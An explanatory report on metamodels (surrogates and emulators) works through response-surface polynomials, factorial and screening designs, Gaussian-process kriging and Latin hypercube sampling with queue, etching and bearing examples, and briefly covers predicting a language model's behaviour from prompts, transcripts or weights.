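# Metamodels: predicting what another model will do

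## What a metamodel is and why people build one

A metamodel is a model built to predict the outputs of another model. The original model is most often a simulator, a computer program that imitates a physical or social system such as a climate, a queue or a colliding car. Engineers and statisticians have fitted metamodels to simulators since at least the 1960s, and machine-learning researchers now fit them to neural networks. Some fields use "surrogate", "emulator" or "response surface" to mean much the same thing.

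People usually build a metamodel to save time. *Crash Assessment via Mesh-Based Graph Neural Networks and Physics-Aware Attention* (2026) reports that simulating a full-vehicle crash takes about 10 to 15 hours on a computing cluster. A designer who wants to compare a thousand body shapes therefore cannot simulate them all. The researchers trained a neural network on finished simulations, and it predicts the whole crash sequence for a new design in about 2.6 seconds. They timed it on a reduced model that takes the ordinary simulator about 15 minutes, so the measured speedup is roughly 350-fold. They also give a figure of up to 20,000-fold, but there they assume that a network for the full vehicle would be just as fast.

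A metamodel can also be a formula short enough to work out by hand. Barton (2020), in *Tutorial*, an introduction for simulation engineers, fits one to a simulated queue with a single server. One customer arrives per unit of time on average, and the question is how the average wait depends on *x*, the average time it takes to serve someone. Barton simulated the queue at six values of *x* between 0.7 and 0.95, three times each, with 5,000 customers per run. The best-fitting quadratic curve through the results is

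$$\text{average wait} \approx 269.9 - 708.3x + 466.5x^2$$

and a computer evaluates it in far less than a millisecond.

### The general form

Write *f* for the original model and *x* for one input to it, which may be a long list of numbers. A metamodel needs a distribution *D* over the inputs, which fixes how much each region of them counts. It needs a family *G* of simpler functions to choose from, such as all quadratic curves, and a measure ℓ of how bad a wrong prediction is, often the squared difference. The metamodel is then the member *g* of the family with the smallest expected error:

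$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\ell(g(x), f(x))\right]$$

Nobody can compute that expectation exactly, because that would require running *f* on every possible input. The modeller runs *f* on *n* chosen inputs and looks for a *g* that fits those runs. *Emulating computer models with high-dimensional count output* points out that this leaves uncertainty about every input that nobody has run. Not every fitting method literally minimises the expected error, but every method can be judged by it. If the original model involves chance, two runs on the same input can give different outputs, so the modeller must first decide which property of the output to predict, such as its mean or its 90th percentile. In Barton's queue it is the mean.

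Fidelity is how closely the predictions of *g* match the outputs of *f*. Because of the *D* in the formula, it is only meaningful for a stated set of inputs. For the queue, queueing theory gives the exact long-run wait, *x*²/(1 − *x*). Between service times of 0.7 and 0.95, where Barton ran the simulation, the quadratic stays within about 2.5 time units of the exact wait, which rises from under 2 to 18. At a service time of 0.5, the exact wait is 0.5 time units but the quadratic gives 32, and you couldn't tell from its formula that it fails there. In *The role of statistical methodology in simulation*, Kleijnen (1978) describes a metamodel as approximating the simulation only "within a specific experimental area", and one of his remedies for a bad fit is to make that area smaller.

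A metamodel with high fidelity can still be wrong about the world. As Kleijnen describes it, the real system responds to a large and unknown number of factors, while the simulator includes far fewer and lumps the rest together as random numbers. The metamodel then approximates the simulator. Either approximation can introduce errors, but fidelity measures only how closely the metamodel matches the simulator.

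*When the implementation matters more than the algorithm* (2026) describes an emulator of a surrogate that earlier researchers had fitted to a simulation of an office building. The emulator served as a common test problem that optimisation software could run quickly. On about 200,000 test points, it matched the surrogate with an R² of at least 0.96 (R² is the share of the variation in the outputs that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect), but it matched the building simulation poorly on two of the three outputs. The surrogate covered a much narrower range than the simulation. One output, measured in kelvin-hours per year, never passed about 1,500 in the surrogate's sample but reached 15,000 in the simulation. So the emulator accurately copied an inaccurate surrogate, and whether the simulation matches the actual office is a separate question. The paper says that anyone who wants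 to use the designs it found should simulate them afresh first.

### Where the name came from

The word "metamodel" comes from management science. In *The Sources and Uses of Sensitivity Information*, Blanning (1974) proposed metamodels as a tool for sensitivity analysis, which measures how fast a model's outputs change as its inputs change. Optimisation methods often yield this information with little extra computation, but with a simulation the analyst has to run the program repeatedly with slightly different inputs, which can take a lot of computation. Blanning wanted a metamodel to provide the same numbers with less. Michel and Permut (1975), in *A Comment on Blanning's “The Sources and Uses of Sensitivity Information”*, called it a "nonconventional source" of sensitivity information.

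The idea still lacked a method for building the metamodel, and Kleijnen (1975), in *A Comment on Blanning's “Metamodel for Sensitivity Analysis”*, proposed linear regression, which most scientists already knew. He also explained how to use the sensitivities. Some inputs are decisions, such as the number of service stations, and knowing how sensitive the output is to them helps a manager choose well. Other inputs belong to the environment, such as the rate at which customers arrive, and the output's sensitivity to these indicates how far the manager can trust the choice. If that sensitivity is high, the manager needs either a good estimate of the arrival rate or a decision that is less than optimal but still works well when the estimate is off. Blanning's reply, *Response to Michel, Kleijnen and Permut*, added that when a forecasting model feeds a decision model, an analyst could build a metamodel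 of each and combine them using the chain rule of calculus, which multiplies their sensitivities.

Barton credits Blanning with the term "metamodel" and the concept, and Kleijnen with making them popular. The procedure is older than the term, and Barton cites a 1966 article by Burdick and Naylor on the design of simulation experiments for industrial systems as an early formal description. That article already considered models with several outputs.

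In software engineering, a metamodel is the definition of a modelling language. It lists the kinds of element that a diagram or specification may contain and the rules for combining them. A model conforms to its metamodel roughly as a sentence conforms to a grammar. A metamodel in this sense makes no predictions and has little in common with the kind this report covers.

### Four purposes

*A methodology for fitting and validating metamodels in simulation* (Kleijnen and Sargent, 2000) lists four possible goals for a metamodel: understanding, prediction, optimisation, and verification and validation.

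Understanding here means seeing the general relation between inputs and outputs, which is often hard to see in thousands of lines of simulation code. In Barton's quadratic, the coefficient of the squared term is positive, so the wait grows faster and faster as service slows down. When there are dozens of inputs on a common scale, the analyst can compare the sizes of their coefficients to see which inputs matter and which can be dropped. Kleijnen complained in 1978 that simulation results hold, strictly speaking, only for the exact settings of the runs, and that the "mass of data" the runs produce "may turn into a mess". A fitted formula is one way to summarize that data.

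Prediction means using the metamodel instead of running the original model again. The emulator in *Gaussian process emulation to improve efficiency of computationally intensive multidisease models* estimates how common several chronic diseases will be in future years. It takes a few seconds on a two-core laptop, while 1,000 runs of the simulation took more than 11 hours on a 208-core cluster. A model's speed can determine whether anyone uses it at all. *A Gaussian process approach for rapid evaluation of skin tension* (2025) notes that a skin simulation that takes hours doesn't help a clinic that needs the analysis quickly.

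Optimisation is the search for the best input. A search program may try many thousands of candidates, too many to simulate, so it tries them on the metamodel. Accuracy over the whole range of inputs matters less here. Kleijnen advises fitting a metamodel to a small area, finding the direction in which the output improves, and moving that way.

Verification means checking whether a program does what its designers intended, and validation means checking whether the simulated system resembles the real one closely enough. A metamodel can help with both because it shows how the simulator behaves overall. If the formula fitted to a queue simulation predicts shorter waits as service gets slower, either the fit is bad or the simulation has a bug.

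### Seven steps

Barton sets out the work in seven steps.

1. Decide what the metamodel is for. A rough one that only sorts important inputs from unimportant ones can be perfectly good at that, and Barton warns against later using it for prediction or, worse, optimisation.
2. Choose the inputs and outputs. The inputs should include whatever the decision-maker might change, plus the outside conditions that affect the result. Every extra input generally means more runs. Modellers usually fit a separate metamodel for each output.
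3. Choose the type of metamodel, for example a polynomial, a Gaussian process (a method that also states how uncertain it is at each point) or a neural network.
4. Choose the experimental design, the plan that says on which inputs to run the original model. This comes after the choice of type because the grid-like designs that suit polynomials can cause serious numerical trouble for Gaussian processes.
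5. Run the original model according to the plan and fit the metamodel to the results.
6. Check whether the fidelity is good enough for the purpose, for instance by comparing predictions with runs that played no part in the fitting. If it isn't, go back, usually to step 3.
7. Use the metamodel for the purpose chosen in step 1.

Nearly all the computing goes into step 5. *The relative role of direct orbital forcing versus CO2 and ice feedbacks* describes a climate emulator that covers the last 2.58 million years in minutes on a desktop computer. The full climate model, at its best speed of about 120 simulated years per day, would need around 59 years. But the researchers first had to run the full model 182 times, for much shorter spans, to get data for fitting the emulator. That effort is worthwhile when there are many more questions to ask than full-model runs to make. For a handful of questions,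 running the original model takes less computing and is safer.

### When the original model is a neural network

A neural network is a function made of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the outputs of earlier units by numbers called weights, adds the results, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. The numbers that the units compute for a given input are called the network's activations.

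A language model is a neural network that takes in text, called the prompt, and assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. A program picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process to produce answers, computer code or long stretches of reasoning. The choice usually involves chance, so the same prompt can lead to different answers.

Developers usually train language models in at least two stages, as *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) explains. Pre-training comes first and accounts for most of the training, using a very large body of text. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller, specially prepared set of examples to adapt it to a task or to people's preferences. In the cases the paper compares, fine-tuning took less than a tenth as much computing as the original training. Fine-tuning can also turn a language model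 into a metamodel if the examples consist of another model's behaviour.

A trained network is a function from inputs to outputs, so the general form above applies to it unchanged, but the motive for building a metamodel is often different. A language model may answer in seconds, and its users want some warning of how it will behave on a question before they rely on the answer. A metamodel of a neural network can also use more kinds of input than a metamodel of a crash simulator, which normally receives only the car design that the simulator itself receives.

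The most obvious information to give a metamodel is the prompt, and a metamodel that uses only the prompt can make its prediction before the language model runs. A metamodel can also use the training data. In that case, one "run" of the original model means training a network on a selection of examples and recording its output on a fixed input. The metamodel predicts that output from the selection.

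A third possibility is a transcript, the written record of a single run. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland, 2026) formalizes this version. In one run, a language model *M* takes a prompt *P* and produces reasoning *R* and an answer *A*. The metamodel reads all three and predicts some statistic of how *M* would answer related prompts, without running *M* on any of them. One such statistic is the probability that another run on the same prompt would end in the same answer. Running *M* ten more times would estimate that probability directly, but it would take ten times the compute for every question. That matters because Levy and colleagues want to use the predictions at scale, to decide for each query whether a system should abstain or pass the case to a person.

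The last two kinds of input, activations and weights, come from inside the network, so only someone with access to its internals can use them. Activations exist only while the network is processing something, so a metamodel that reads them needs at least part of a run. Weights are available as soon as training ends, so a metamodel could in principle use them to predict how a network will perform before anyone runs the trained network.

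## Polynomial metamodels and planned experiments

The oldest metamodels are polynomials, which are sums of terms such as *x*₁, *x*₁² and *x*₁*x*₂, each multiplied by a coefficient. Chemists fitted them to physical experiments before anyone fitted them to simulators, and for similar reasons. Every run took time and materials, nobody had a formula for how the output depended on the inputs, and the experimenters wanted to find good settings without trying every possible one.

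### The response surface method

*On the Experimental Attainment of Optimum Conditions* (Box and Wilson, 1951) described a method for finding the best conditions for a chemical process. Box later explained in *Product Design with Response Surface Methods* why the method works in stages. Industrial results often came back within days or even hours, so experimenters had no reason to plan the whole investigation at the start, when they knew least.

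The experimenters first run the process at a few planned settings around the current one. They fit a first-order polynomial to the results:

$$\hat{y} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \cdots + b_kx_k$$

With two inputs this is a tilted plane. Almost any smooth surface is close to flat over a small enough area, so a plane is a reasonable approximation there. The experimenters then move in the direction in which the plane rises fastest, running the process at each step, until the output stops improving. They then plan a new set of runs, fit a new plane and repeat the search. Near the maximum the surface curves and a plane no longer fits, so they switch to a second-order polynomial, which adds the squares of the inputs and the products of pairs of inputs. They find its peak by setting its derivatives to zero. For example, *ŷ* = 50 + 8*x*₁ + 3*x*₂ − 7*x*₁² − 3*x*₂² − 4*x*₁*x*₂ peaks at about *x*₁ =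 0.53 and *x*₂ = 0.15.

Inputs come in different units, so experimenters usually code them first. NIST's *Single response*, part of the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives the formula:

$$x = \frac{X - (X_{\text{high}} + X_{\text{low}})/2}{(X_{\text{high}} - X_{\text{low}})/2}$$

Here *X* is the input in its own units. The lowest planned value becomes −1, the middle 0 and the highest +1.

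*Steepest Ascent and Ridge Analysis*, a textbook chapter, follows one search from start to finish. The process was plasma etching, a step in making computer chips, and the goal was an etch rate of about 1,000 ångströms per minute. The inputs were the gap between two electrodes (1.2 or 1.6 cm) and the power (275 or 325 watts). The four combinations gave rates between 670 and 890, and four more runs at the midpoint gave between 720 and 780. The fitted plane was

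$$\hat{y} = 758.75 - 66.25x_1 + 43.75x_2$$

with *x*₁ for the coded gap and *x*₂ for the coded power. The rate therefore rises fastest when the gap shrinks and the power grows by 43.75/66.25, or 0.66, coded units for each unit of gap. In ordinary units that is 16.5 watts more for every 0.2 cm less. The experimenters took three steps from the midpoint:

| Gap (cm) | Power (watts) | Predicted rate | Observed rate |
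|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 316.5 | 854 | 845 |
| 1.0 | 333.0 | 949 | 950 |
| 0.8 | 349.5 | 1,044 | 1,040 |

The last two settings lie outside the range of the original runs, and the plane still predicted their results almost perfectly. The experimenters didn't have to rely on its predictions, because they ran the process at every step. Even after this success, the usual advice is to plan a new experiment around the new best setting before going further.

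Noise in the runs can make the direction of improvement uncertain. In NIST's example, five runs of a chemical process at the same setting gave yields anywhere from 30% to 48%. The fitted coefficient for temperature was −1.3, with a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of about 3.6, so choosing whether to raise or lower the temperature was close to a guess. The much larger coefficient for reaction time was more informative. The estimated direction also depends on how the inputs are coded, so two experimenters who choose different ranges for the same inputs will follow different paths.

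Simulation analysts took over the method almost unchanged. Kleijnen (2017), in *Simulation Optimization through Regression or Kriging Metamodels*, cites a survey that found it the most popular way of optimising with metamodels. It can stop at a local optimum and miss a better one, so he recommends restarting the search elsewhere if time permits. *Historical Perspective*, from the same textbook as the etching example, lists more drawbacks. Each stage makes little use of data from earlier stages, and the method depends so much on the analyst's judgement that two competent teams rarely end up with the same runs and fitted model.

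### Fitting by least squares

Suppose there are *n* runs. Put their outputs in a column *y*, and build a table *X* with one row per run and one column per coefficient. The first column is all ones, for the constant *b*₀, and the others hold the values of *x*₁, *x*₂ and any squares or products in the polynomial. The predictions are then *Xb*, and the sum of the squared errors is (*y* − *Xb*)′(*y* − *Xb*), where the prime swaps rows and columns. Setting the derivative with respect to *b* to zero gives *X*′*Xb* = *X*′*y*, and so

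$$b = (X'X)^{-1}X'y$$

Statisticians call this linear regression even when the fitted curve bends, because the prediction is linear in the coefficients. The formula gives the best coefficients in one step, but it works only if *X*′*X* has an inverse. This requires at least as many different settings as coefficients, and no column of *X* can be a linear combination of the others.

A good experimental design makes the calculation easy. In the etching experiment, the coded columns are orthogonal, meaning that the row-by-row products of any two columns add up to zero. Each input's coefficient is then half the difference between the average results at its high and low settings. At the corners of the design, the runs at 325 watts averaged 810 and those at 275 watts averaged 722.5, so the coefficient for power is 43.75.

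### Why not change one input at a time?

The most obvious way to study several inputs is to start from a base setting and change them one by one. Kleijnen (2004), in *An overview of the design and analysis of simulation experiments*, calls this the most popular design and also an inferior one. Box (1989), in *Do Interactions Matter?*, shows why with an experiment at SKF, a maker of ball bearings. The engineers varied the heat treatment of the inner ring, the osculation of the outer ring (how closely its groove fits the curve of the balls) and the design of the cage that holds the balls. The cage turned out to matter little. Averaged over the two cages, the relative lifetimes were:

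| | Low osculation | High osculation |
|---|---|---|
| Low heat treatment | 18 | 23 |
| High heat treatment | 21 | 106 |

An engineer who changed one input at a time would have seen lifetimes of 18, 23 and 21 and concluded that neither change was worth much. Adding the two gains predicts a lifetime of 26 for both changes together, but the actual figure was 106. This is an interaction, where the effect of one input depends on the level of another. Manufacturers had been making such bearings for decades, and Box thinks they missed the improvement because most engineers changed only one input at a time in their experiments.

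More runs of the same kind wouldn't have helped. If the base setting is (0, 0) and the other runs are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the product *x*₁*x*₂ is zero in every run. *X* then has a column of zeros, *X*′*X* has no inverse, and no amount of repetition reveals the interaction. A factorial design avoids this by including every combination of the chosen levels. With coded inputs *h* for heat and *o* for osculation, the four bearing results give

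$$\hat{y} = 42 + 21.5h + 22.5o + 20ho$$

Even without interactions, changing one input at a time wastes runs if the output is noisy, because it estimates each effect by comparing one run with the base run. A factorial design uses every run to estimate every effect. For eleven inputs, changing one at a time takes 12 runs, as does a Plackett–Burman design, a balanced plan from the 1940s. But the Plackett–Burman design estimates each effect by comparing the average of six runs with the average of the other six. If the inputs don't interact, its estimates have a sixth of the variance.

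The drawback of full factorial designs is the number of runs they need. In a NASA lecture, Parker (2021) describes an airflow simulation of a vehicle with seven inputs. A pilot study that changed one input at a time couldn't show how the inputs interact, but a grid with ten levels of each input would have taken ten million runs. Two levels of each would take only 2⁷ = 128 runs, but couldn't show whether the output curves between them. A common remedy is the central composite design, which adds a run at the centre and a pair of runs along each axis, enough to fit a second-order polynomial.

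Fractional factorial designs run only some of the combinations. Kleijnen shows how to fit a first-order polynomial in seven inputs with eight runs. The design uses all eight combinations of the first three inputs and sets each of the other four by multiplying the coded values of two or more of those three. This makes some effects impossible to tell apart. If SKF's engineers had halved their runs by setting the cage design to the product of heat and osculation, the large interaction between heat and osculation would have looked like an effect of the cage. Repeating each run with every input switched to its other level separates an input's own effect from interactions between pairs, but it doubles the number of runs.

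### Screening hundreds of inputs

Many simulators have far more inputs than these designs can comfortably handle. In *Finding the Important Factors in Large Discrete-Event Simulation*, Kleijnen, Bettonvil and Persson (2003) studied an Ericsson supply chain using a simulator that had 92 inputs and took 40 minutes per run. A full second-order polynomial in 92 inputs has 4,371 coefficients. A screening design is used only to find the few inputs that matter, so that later experiments can concentrate on them.

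Their method, sequential bifurcation, tests inputs in groups. The researchers first set all 92 inputs to the levels expected to make costs low, then to those expected to make costs high. The simulated weekly cost rose from about 4.0 million to 34.0 million. With only the 79 inputs that the company controls at their high-cost levels, the cost was 9.3 million. Those 79 inputs therefore accounted for about 5 of the 30 million, and the other 13, such as customer demand, for the rest. The researchers kept splitting the groups that had a clear effect and dropped the others. One comparison eliminated 30 inputs at once. After running 21 settings five times each, they had identified 11 important inputs. Demand for a single fast-selling product accounted for more than half of the total effect. Kleijnen (2005), in *Forty Years of Statistical Design and Analysis of Simulation Experiments (DASE)*, notes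 that a Plackett–Burman design for the same simulator would have needed 96 settings.

That saving depends on the analyst knowing in advance whether each input pushes the output up or down, because otherwise two large effects in one group could cancel out. A low-order polynomial must also fit reasonably well, and an input with no effect of its own must not interact with any other. The researchers suspected that interactions mattered, so they repeated the procedure with mirror-image runs. The sizes of the effects changed, but the same 11 inputs ranked highest. In a newer version of the supply chain, they also moved all the supposedly unimportant inputs from low to high together, and the cost changed no more than noise could explain.

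The ranking also depends on the range chosen for each input. Ericsson supplied no ranges, so Kleijnen and colleagues varied most inputs by 5% but transport speeds by 25%. Several transport inputs made the list, but a narrower range would have shrunk their effects.

No experimental strategy works well on every surface. In *Integration of Techniques in Process Development*, Box imagines a game in which one player picks a strategy and a devil's advocate then picks a surface to defeat it. The advocate picks a surface with large interactions if the player varies one factor at a time, and one with many bumps if the player uses steepest ascent.

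### A queue that no polynomial fits

Barton's queue, with one server and one arrival per unit of time on average, is a surface that defeats polynomials. The simulator itself is very simple. As Kleijnen writes it, the wait of customer *i* is

$$w_i = \max(w_{i-1} + t_{i-1} - a_i,\; 0)$$

where *t*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous customer's service time and *aᵢ* is the time between the two arrivals. Both are random.

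Write *s* for the mean service time and *W* for the long-run average wait. In this kind of queue, each person whom a new customer finds ahead of them still needs *s* units of service on average, including the one at the counter. With one arrival per unit of time, the average number of people present equals the average time each spends there, *W* + *s*. So *W* = *s*(*W* + *s*), which gives the exact formula from the previous section:

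$$W = \frac{s^2}{1-s}$$

Barton also fitted a straight line, −44.19 + 61.42*s*, to the 18 runs behind the quadratic from the previous section. Here both are next to the exact wait:

| Mean service time *s* | Exact wait | Line | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1.6 | −1.2 | 2.7 |
| 0.75 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 0.80 | 3.2 | 4.9 | 1.8 |
| 0.85 | 4.8 | 8.0 | 4.9 |
| 0.90 | 8.1 | 11.1 | 10.3 |
| 0.95 | 18.1 | 14.2 | 18.0 |
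| 1.00 | unbounded | 17.2 | 28.1 |

At a service time of 0.70, the straight line predicts a negative wait, which is impossible. The quadratic is closer overall, but its predicted wait falls as service time increases from 0.70 to about 0.76, while the true wait rises. A manager who relied on it would conclude that a slightly slower server shortens the wait.

Adding terms doesn't solve this. Barton's cubic comes closer to the simulated waits overall, but it too falls in places where the wait should rise. Further terms improve the fit near the six settings but make the curve swing more widely between them. Barton (1998) explains in *Simulation Metamodels* that a high-order polynomial fits well by making large oscillations cancel each other out, so small changes in the data can disrupt this cancellation.

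The polynomial does worse outside the range of the runs. At *s* = 1 customers arrive as fast as the server can handle them, and the average wait has no limit, but a polynomial of any order has a finite value there. More runs between 0.70 and 0.95 would give more precise coefficients but would not change this. The etching experimenters could extrapolate because they checked each prediction with a new run. Someone who uses a polynomial instead of the simulator has no such check, and should stay inside the range of the runs.

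Noise adds to the difficulty because waits vary much more from run to run when the server is busy, but ordinary least squares gives every run equal weight. Barton estimates that evening out the spread with extra runs would take about 120 more at *s* = 0.95 alone. Fitting the logarithm of the wait takes fewer runs, evens out much of the spread and improves the fit. It also rules out negative predictions, though the prediction at *s* = 1 is still finite.

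### What the coefficients tell you

In its raw form, the line for the queue is hard to interpret. Its slope implies that one extra unit of service time adds 61 units of waiting, but the queue would be unstable long before that. Its constant is a wait of −44 for a server who takes no time at all. With service time coded as *x* = (*s* − 0.825)/0.125, the same two curves become

$$\hat{y} = 6.48 + 7.68x \qquad \text{and} \qquad \hat{y} = 3.08 + 7.68x + 7.29x^2$$

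The constant is now the predicted wait at the middle setting, and the coefficient of *x* in the line is the change from the middle to either end. That coefficient is the same in both formulas, whereas in raw units adding the squared term changes it from 61.42 to −708.3. According to the two coefficients in the quadratic, slowing the server from the middle to the top of the range adds about 15 units of waiting, while slowing it from the bottom to the middle adds only about 0.4.

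Coefficients that are easy to interpret can still be wrong. At the middle setting, the line predicts a wait of 6.5, but the exact value is 3.9. Its slope of 7.7 is a compromise between the true rises of 2.3 over the lower half of the range and 14.2 over the upper half.

Coding also puts the inputs on the common scale needed to rank them by the size of their coefficients, though Kleijnen warns that a statistically significant effect may be too small to matter in practice. When inputs interact, even the phrase "the effect of this input" depends on the coding. Rocke (2026), in *Factorial Designs at Two Levels*, points out that if the low level is 0 instead of −1, a coefficient measures the effect of an input while the others are at their low levels. For the bearings, that coding gives

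$$\hat{y} = 18 + 3h + 5o + 80ho$$

Both bearing formulas reproduce the four lifetimes exactly. In this formula, heat treatment adds 3 to the lifetime, which is its effect when osculation is low. In the −1 to +1 version, it adds 43 (twice the coefficient of 21.5), which is its average effect over both levels of osculation.

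## Gaussian-process metamodels and the choice of runs

A polynomial has one set of coefficients for the whole range, so a run at one end can change the fitted curve at the other. A Gaussian process predicts each new point mainly from the runs nearest to it, and gives the uncertainty of each prediction. Geologists, who used the method first, call it kriging.

### From gold mines to computer programs

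In the early 1950s the South African mining engineer Danie Krige noticed that blocks of ore with rich samples tended to turn out poorer than their samples when mined. The mines chose the blocks with the highest samples, and some of those samples were high by luck. *Kriging* (1996), a short history from the US Geological Survey, says the problem interested Krige because mining companies were basing very large decisions on unreliable estimates. To correct for the luck, he pulled each estimate towards the average of the whole orebody. For example, if a block's samples average 12 grams of gold per tonne, the orebody averages 6, and the block's own samples get a weight of 0.7, the estimate is 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 6 = 10.2 grams per tonne.

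The French engineer Georges Matheron turned this into a general theory in the 1960s and named it after Krige. He gave every sample its own weight. The weights depend on how far each sample is from the location being predicted, and they minimize the expected squared error (Van Beers, 2005, *Kriging Metamodeling in Discrete-Event Simulation*). Cressie (1990), in *The origins of kriging*, defines the method as the best linear prediction in space when the mean is unknown and must also be estimated from the data.

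Geologists use kriging to predict ore grades between drill holes, where each location has two or three coordinates. A simulator's inputs can also serve as coordinates, even if there are dozens of them. Sacks, Welch and colleagues (1989) used kriging this way in *Design and Analysis of Computer Experiments* to predict a program's output between runs.

A good reason to look for an alternative to ordinary regression is that many engineering programs are deterministic, so running one twice on the same input gives the same answer. Least squares treats each output as a polynomial plus a random error that is independent from run to run. A deterministic program has no random error, so any gap between the polynomial and the output is the polynomial's own misfit. In *Metamodels for Computer-Based Engineering Design*, Simpson, Peplinski and colleagues (1997) warned engineers that this makes repeating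 a run pointless and the usual significance tests meaningless, because the tests compare an effect with the size of the random noise. Several published studies had relied on these tests. Simpson and colleagues objected to the statistical claims, but saw no reason to discard a polynomial that agreed well with the program.

Jones, Schonlau and Welch (1998), in *Efficient Global Optimization of Expensive Black-Box Functions*, explain why a polynomial's errors should not be treated as independent random errors. The errors consist of everything the polynomial leaves out, and that depends on the inputs. For example, the straight line that Barton fitted to the queue in the previous section is too high by 3.2 at a mean service time of 0.85 and by 3.3 at 0.86. Errors at neighbouring points are nearly equal, so the error at one point helps to predict the error at the next.

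### The model step by step

The model starts with a constant mean, *m*. The output at any input *x* is *m* plus a departure, and the departures at two inputs have a correlation that falls with the distance between them. Jones and colleagues use

$$\text{corr}(x, x') = \exp\left(-\sum_{h} \theta_h |x_h - x'_h|^{p_h}\right)$$

where *h* runs over the inputs. A large θ means that the output changes quickly as that input moves. The exponent *p* lies between 1 and 2, and higher values suit smoother functions. Analysts usually choose all these numbers by maximum likelihood, which means taking the values that make the observed outputs most probable. With ten inputs there are 22 numbers to choose, counting the mean and the overall variance σ². A full second-order polynomial in ten inputs has 66 coefficients.

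To predict the output at a new input, put the correlations between the runs in a square table *K*, the correlations between the new input and each run in a column *k*, and the outputs of the runs in a column *y*. The prediction and its variance are

$$\hat{y}(x) = m + k'K^{-1}(y - m) \qquad v(x) = \sigma^2\left(1 - k'K^{-1}k\right)$$

The prediction is the mean plus a weighted sum of each run output's deviation from that mean. Runs close to *x* are highly correlated with it and tend to get more weight. The inverse of *K* adjusts the weights for runs that are close to each other and so carry nearly the same information. Jones and colleagues add a term to the variance because the mean is itself an estimate.

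At an input the analyst has already run, the column *k* equals one of the columns of *K*, so the formulas return exactly the observed output, with a variance of zero. Far from every run, all the correlations in *k* are close to zero, so the prediction is close to *m* and the variance is close to σ².

### Two runs of the queue

The queue's exact formula gives average waits of 3.2 at a mean service time of *s* = 0.8 and 8.1 at *s* = 0.9. We can treat these as two runs of a simulator without noise, with their average, 5.65, as the mean and exp(−(*d*/0.1)²/2) as the correlation between outputs at service times a distance *d* apart. The runs are 0.1 apart, so their correlation is 0.607. Their outputs differ from the mean by −2.45 and +2.45, and multiplying these differences by the inverse of the correlation matrix *K* gives −6.23 and +6.23.

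A service time of 0.85 is 0.05 from each run and has a correlation of 0.882 with both:

$$\hat{y}(0.85) = 5.65 + 0.882(-6.23) + 0.882(6.23) = 5.65$$

At 0.95 the nearer run has a correlation of 0.882 and the farther one 0.325:

$$\hat{y}(0.95) = 5.65 + 0.325(-6.23) + 0.882(6.23) \approx 9.12$$

The variances also need σ², and maximum likelihood gives 15.3 for these two runs.

| Mean service time | Exact wait | Prediction | Variance | Standard deviation |
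|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.5 | 5.58 | 15.3 | 3.91 |
| 0.80 | 3.2 | 3.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 4.82 | 5.65 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| 0.90 | 8.1 | 8.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 18.05 | 9.12 | 2.30 | 1.52 |
| 1.00 | unbounded | 8.58 | 8.34 | 2.89 |

Between the runs the metamodel does reasonably well. At 0.85 the exact wait is 1.2 standard deviations below the prediction, an ordinary miss. At 0.95 the exact wait is almost six standard deviations above the prediction. If the metamodel's assumptions were true, a miss that large would happen less than once in 100 million predictions. Just beyond 0.95 the prediction starts to fall back to the mean, while the exact wait rises steeply. At 0.5 the prediction has almost reached the mean and is more than ten times the exact wait.

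The trouble comes from the assumed correlation, which treats the wait as equally changeable everywhere. In fact it changes slowly when the server has time to spare and very fast when the server is nearly always busy. Nothing in two runs reveals this. Replacing the 0.1 in the correlation with another width changes the stated uncertainty, although the data are the same:

| Width | Prediction at 0.95 | Standard deviation |
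|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7.3 | 2.1 |
| 0.1 | 9.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 10.1 | 0.9 |

The widest correlation gives the prediction closest to the true 18.05, but also the most overconfident one. Maximum likelihood can't be used to choose the width with so little data, because for any two runs with different outputs it selects no correlation. The metamodel would then predict 5.65 everywhere except at the runs themselves.

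Jones and colleagues recommend checking the model before using it, and transforming the output if it fails the check. Fitting the logarithms of the two waits with the same correlation only improves the prediction at 0.95 to 9.8. But the exact wait is now about two standard deviations from the prediction, so the stated uncertainty is much more realistic.

In *Designs for Computer Experiments*, Sacks, Schiller and Welch (1989) predicted the output of a program that solves 11 differential equations for the breakdown of propane. Two reaction rates were uncertain, and the researchers made nine runs. Their metamodel added a Gaussian process to a quadratic polynomial, and they chose the runs to suit this combination. The metamodel's average squared error over about 10,000 test inputs was 8 to 10 times lower than that of a plain quadratic fitted to a three-by-three grid of runs. Some of that gain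 may have come from the better choice of runs. In their second example, a methane flame with seven uncertain rates and 79 runs, the metamodel's estimate of its own squared error was only about a third of the error measured at 200 random inputs.

The variance formula is exact only if the correlation is right. Otherwise, a small variance may just mean that the analyst assumed a smooth function.

### Where to put the first runs

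The factorial designs of the previous section put most runs at the edges of the range, because widely separated runs estimate a slope most precisely. With a Gaussian process, each run mainly informs predictions near it, so it makes more sense to spread the runs over the whole region. Statisticians call such designs space-filling. *Latin Hypercubes and Space-filling Designs* (2022) adds that they suit many types of metamodel, which helps when the analyst doesn't yet know which type will fit.

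The most popular space-filling plan for kriging is Latin hypercube sampling, which McKay, Beckman and Conover (1979) introduced in *A Comparison of Three Methods for Selecting Values of Input Variables*. For *n* runs, it works as follows:

1. Divide the range of each input into *n* intervals of equal probability.
2. Draw one value at random from each interval.
3. Match the values of the different inputs at random to make *n* combinations.

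With four runs and two inputs, one possible Latin hypercube is (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4), (4, 2), where each pair is a run and each number is the quarter of the input's range from which its value is taken. A two-by-two grid also has four runs but includes only two values of each input. If the second input doesn't matter, the grid amounts to two cases, each run twice, while the Latin hypercube still covers four values of the first.

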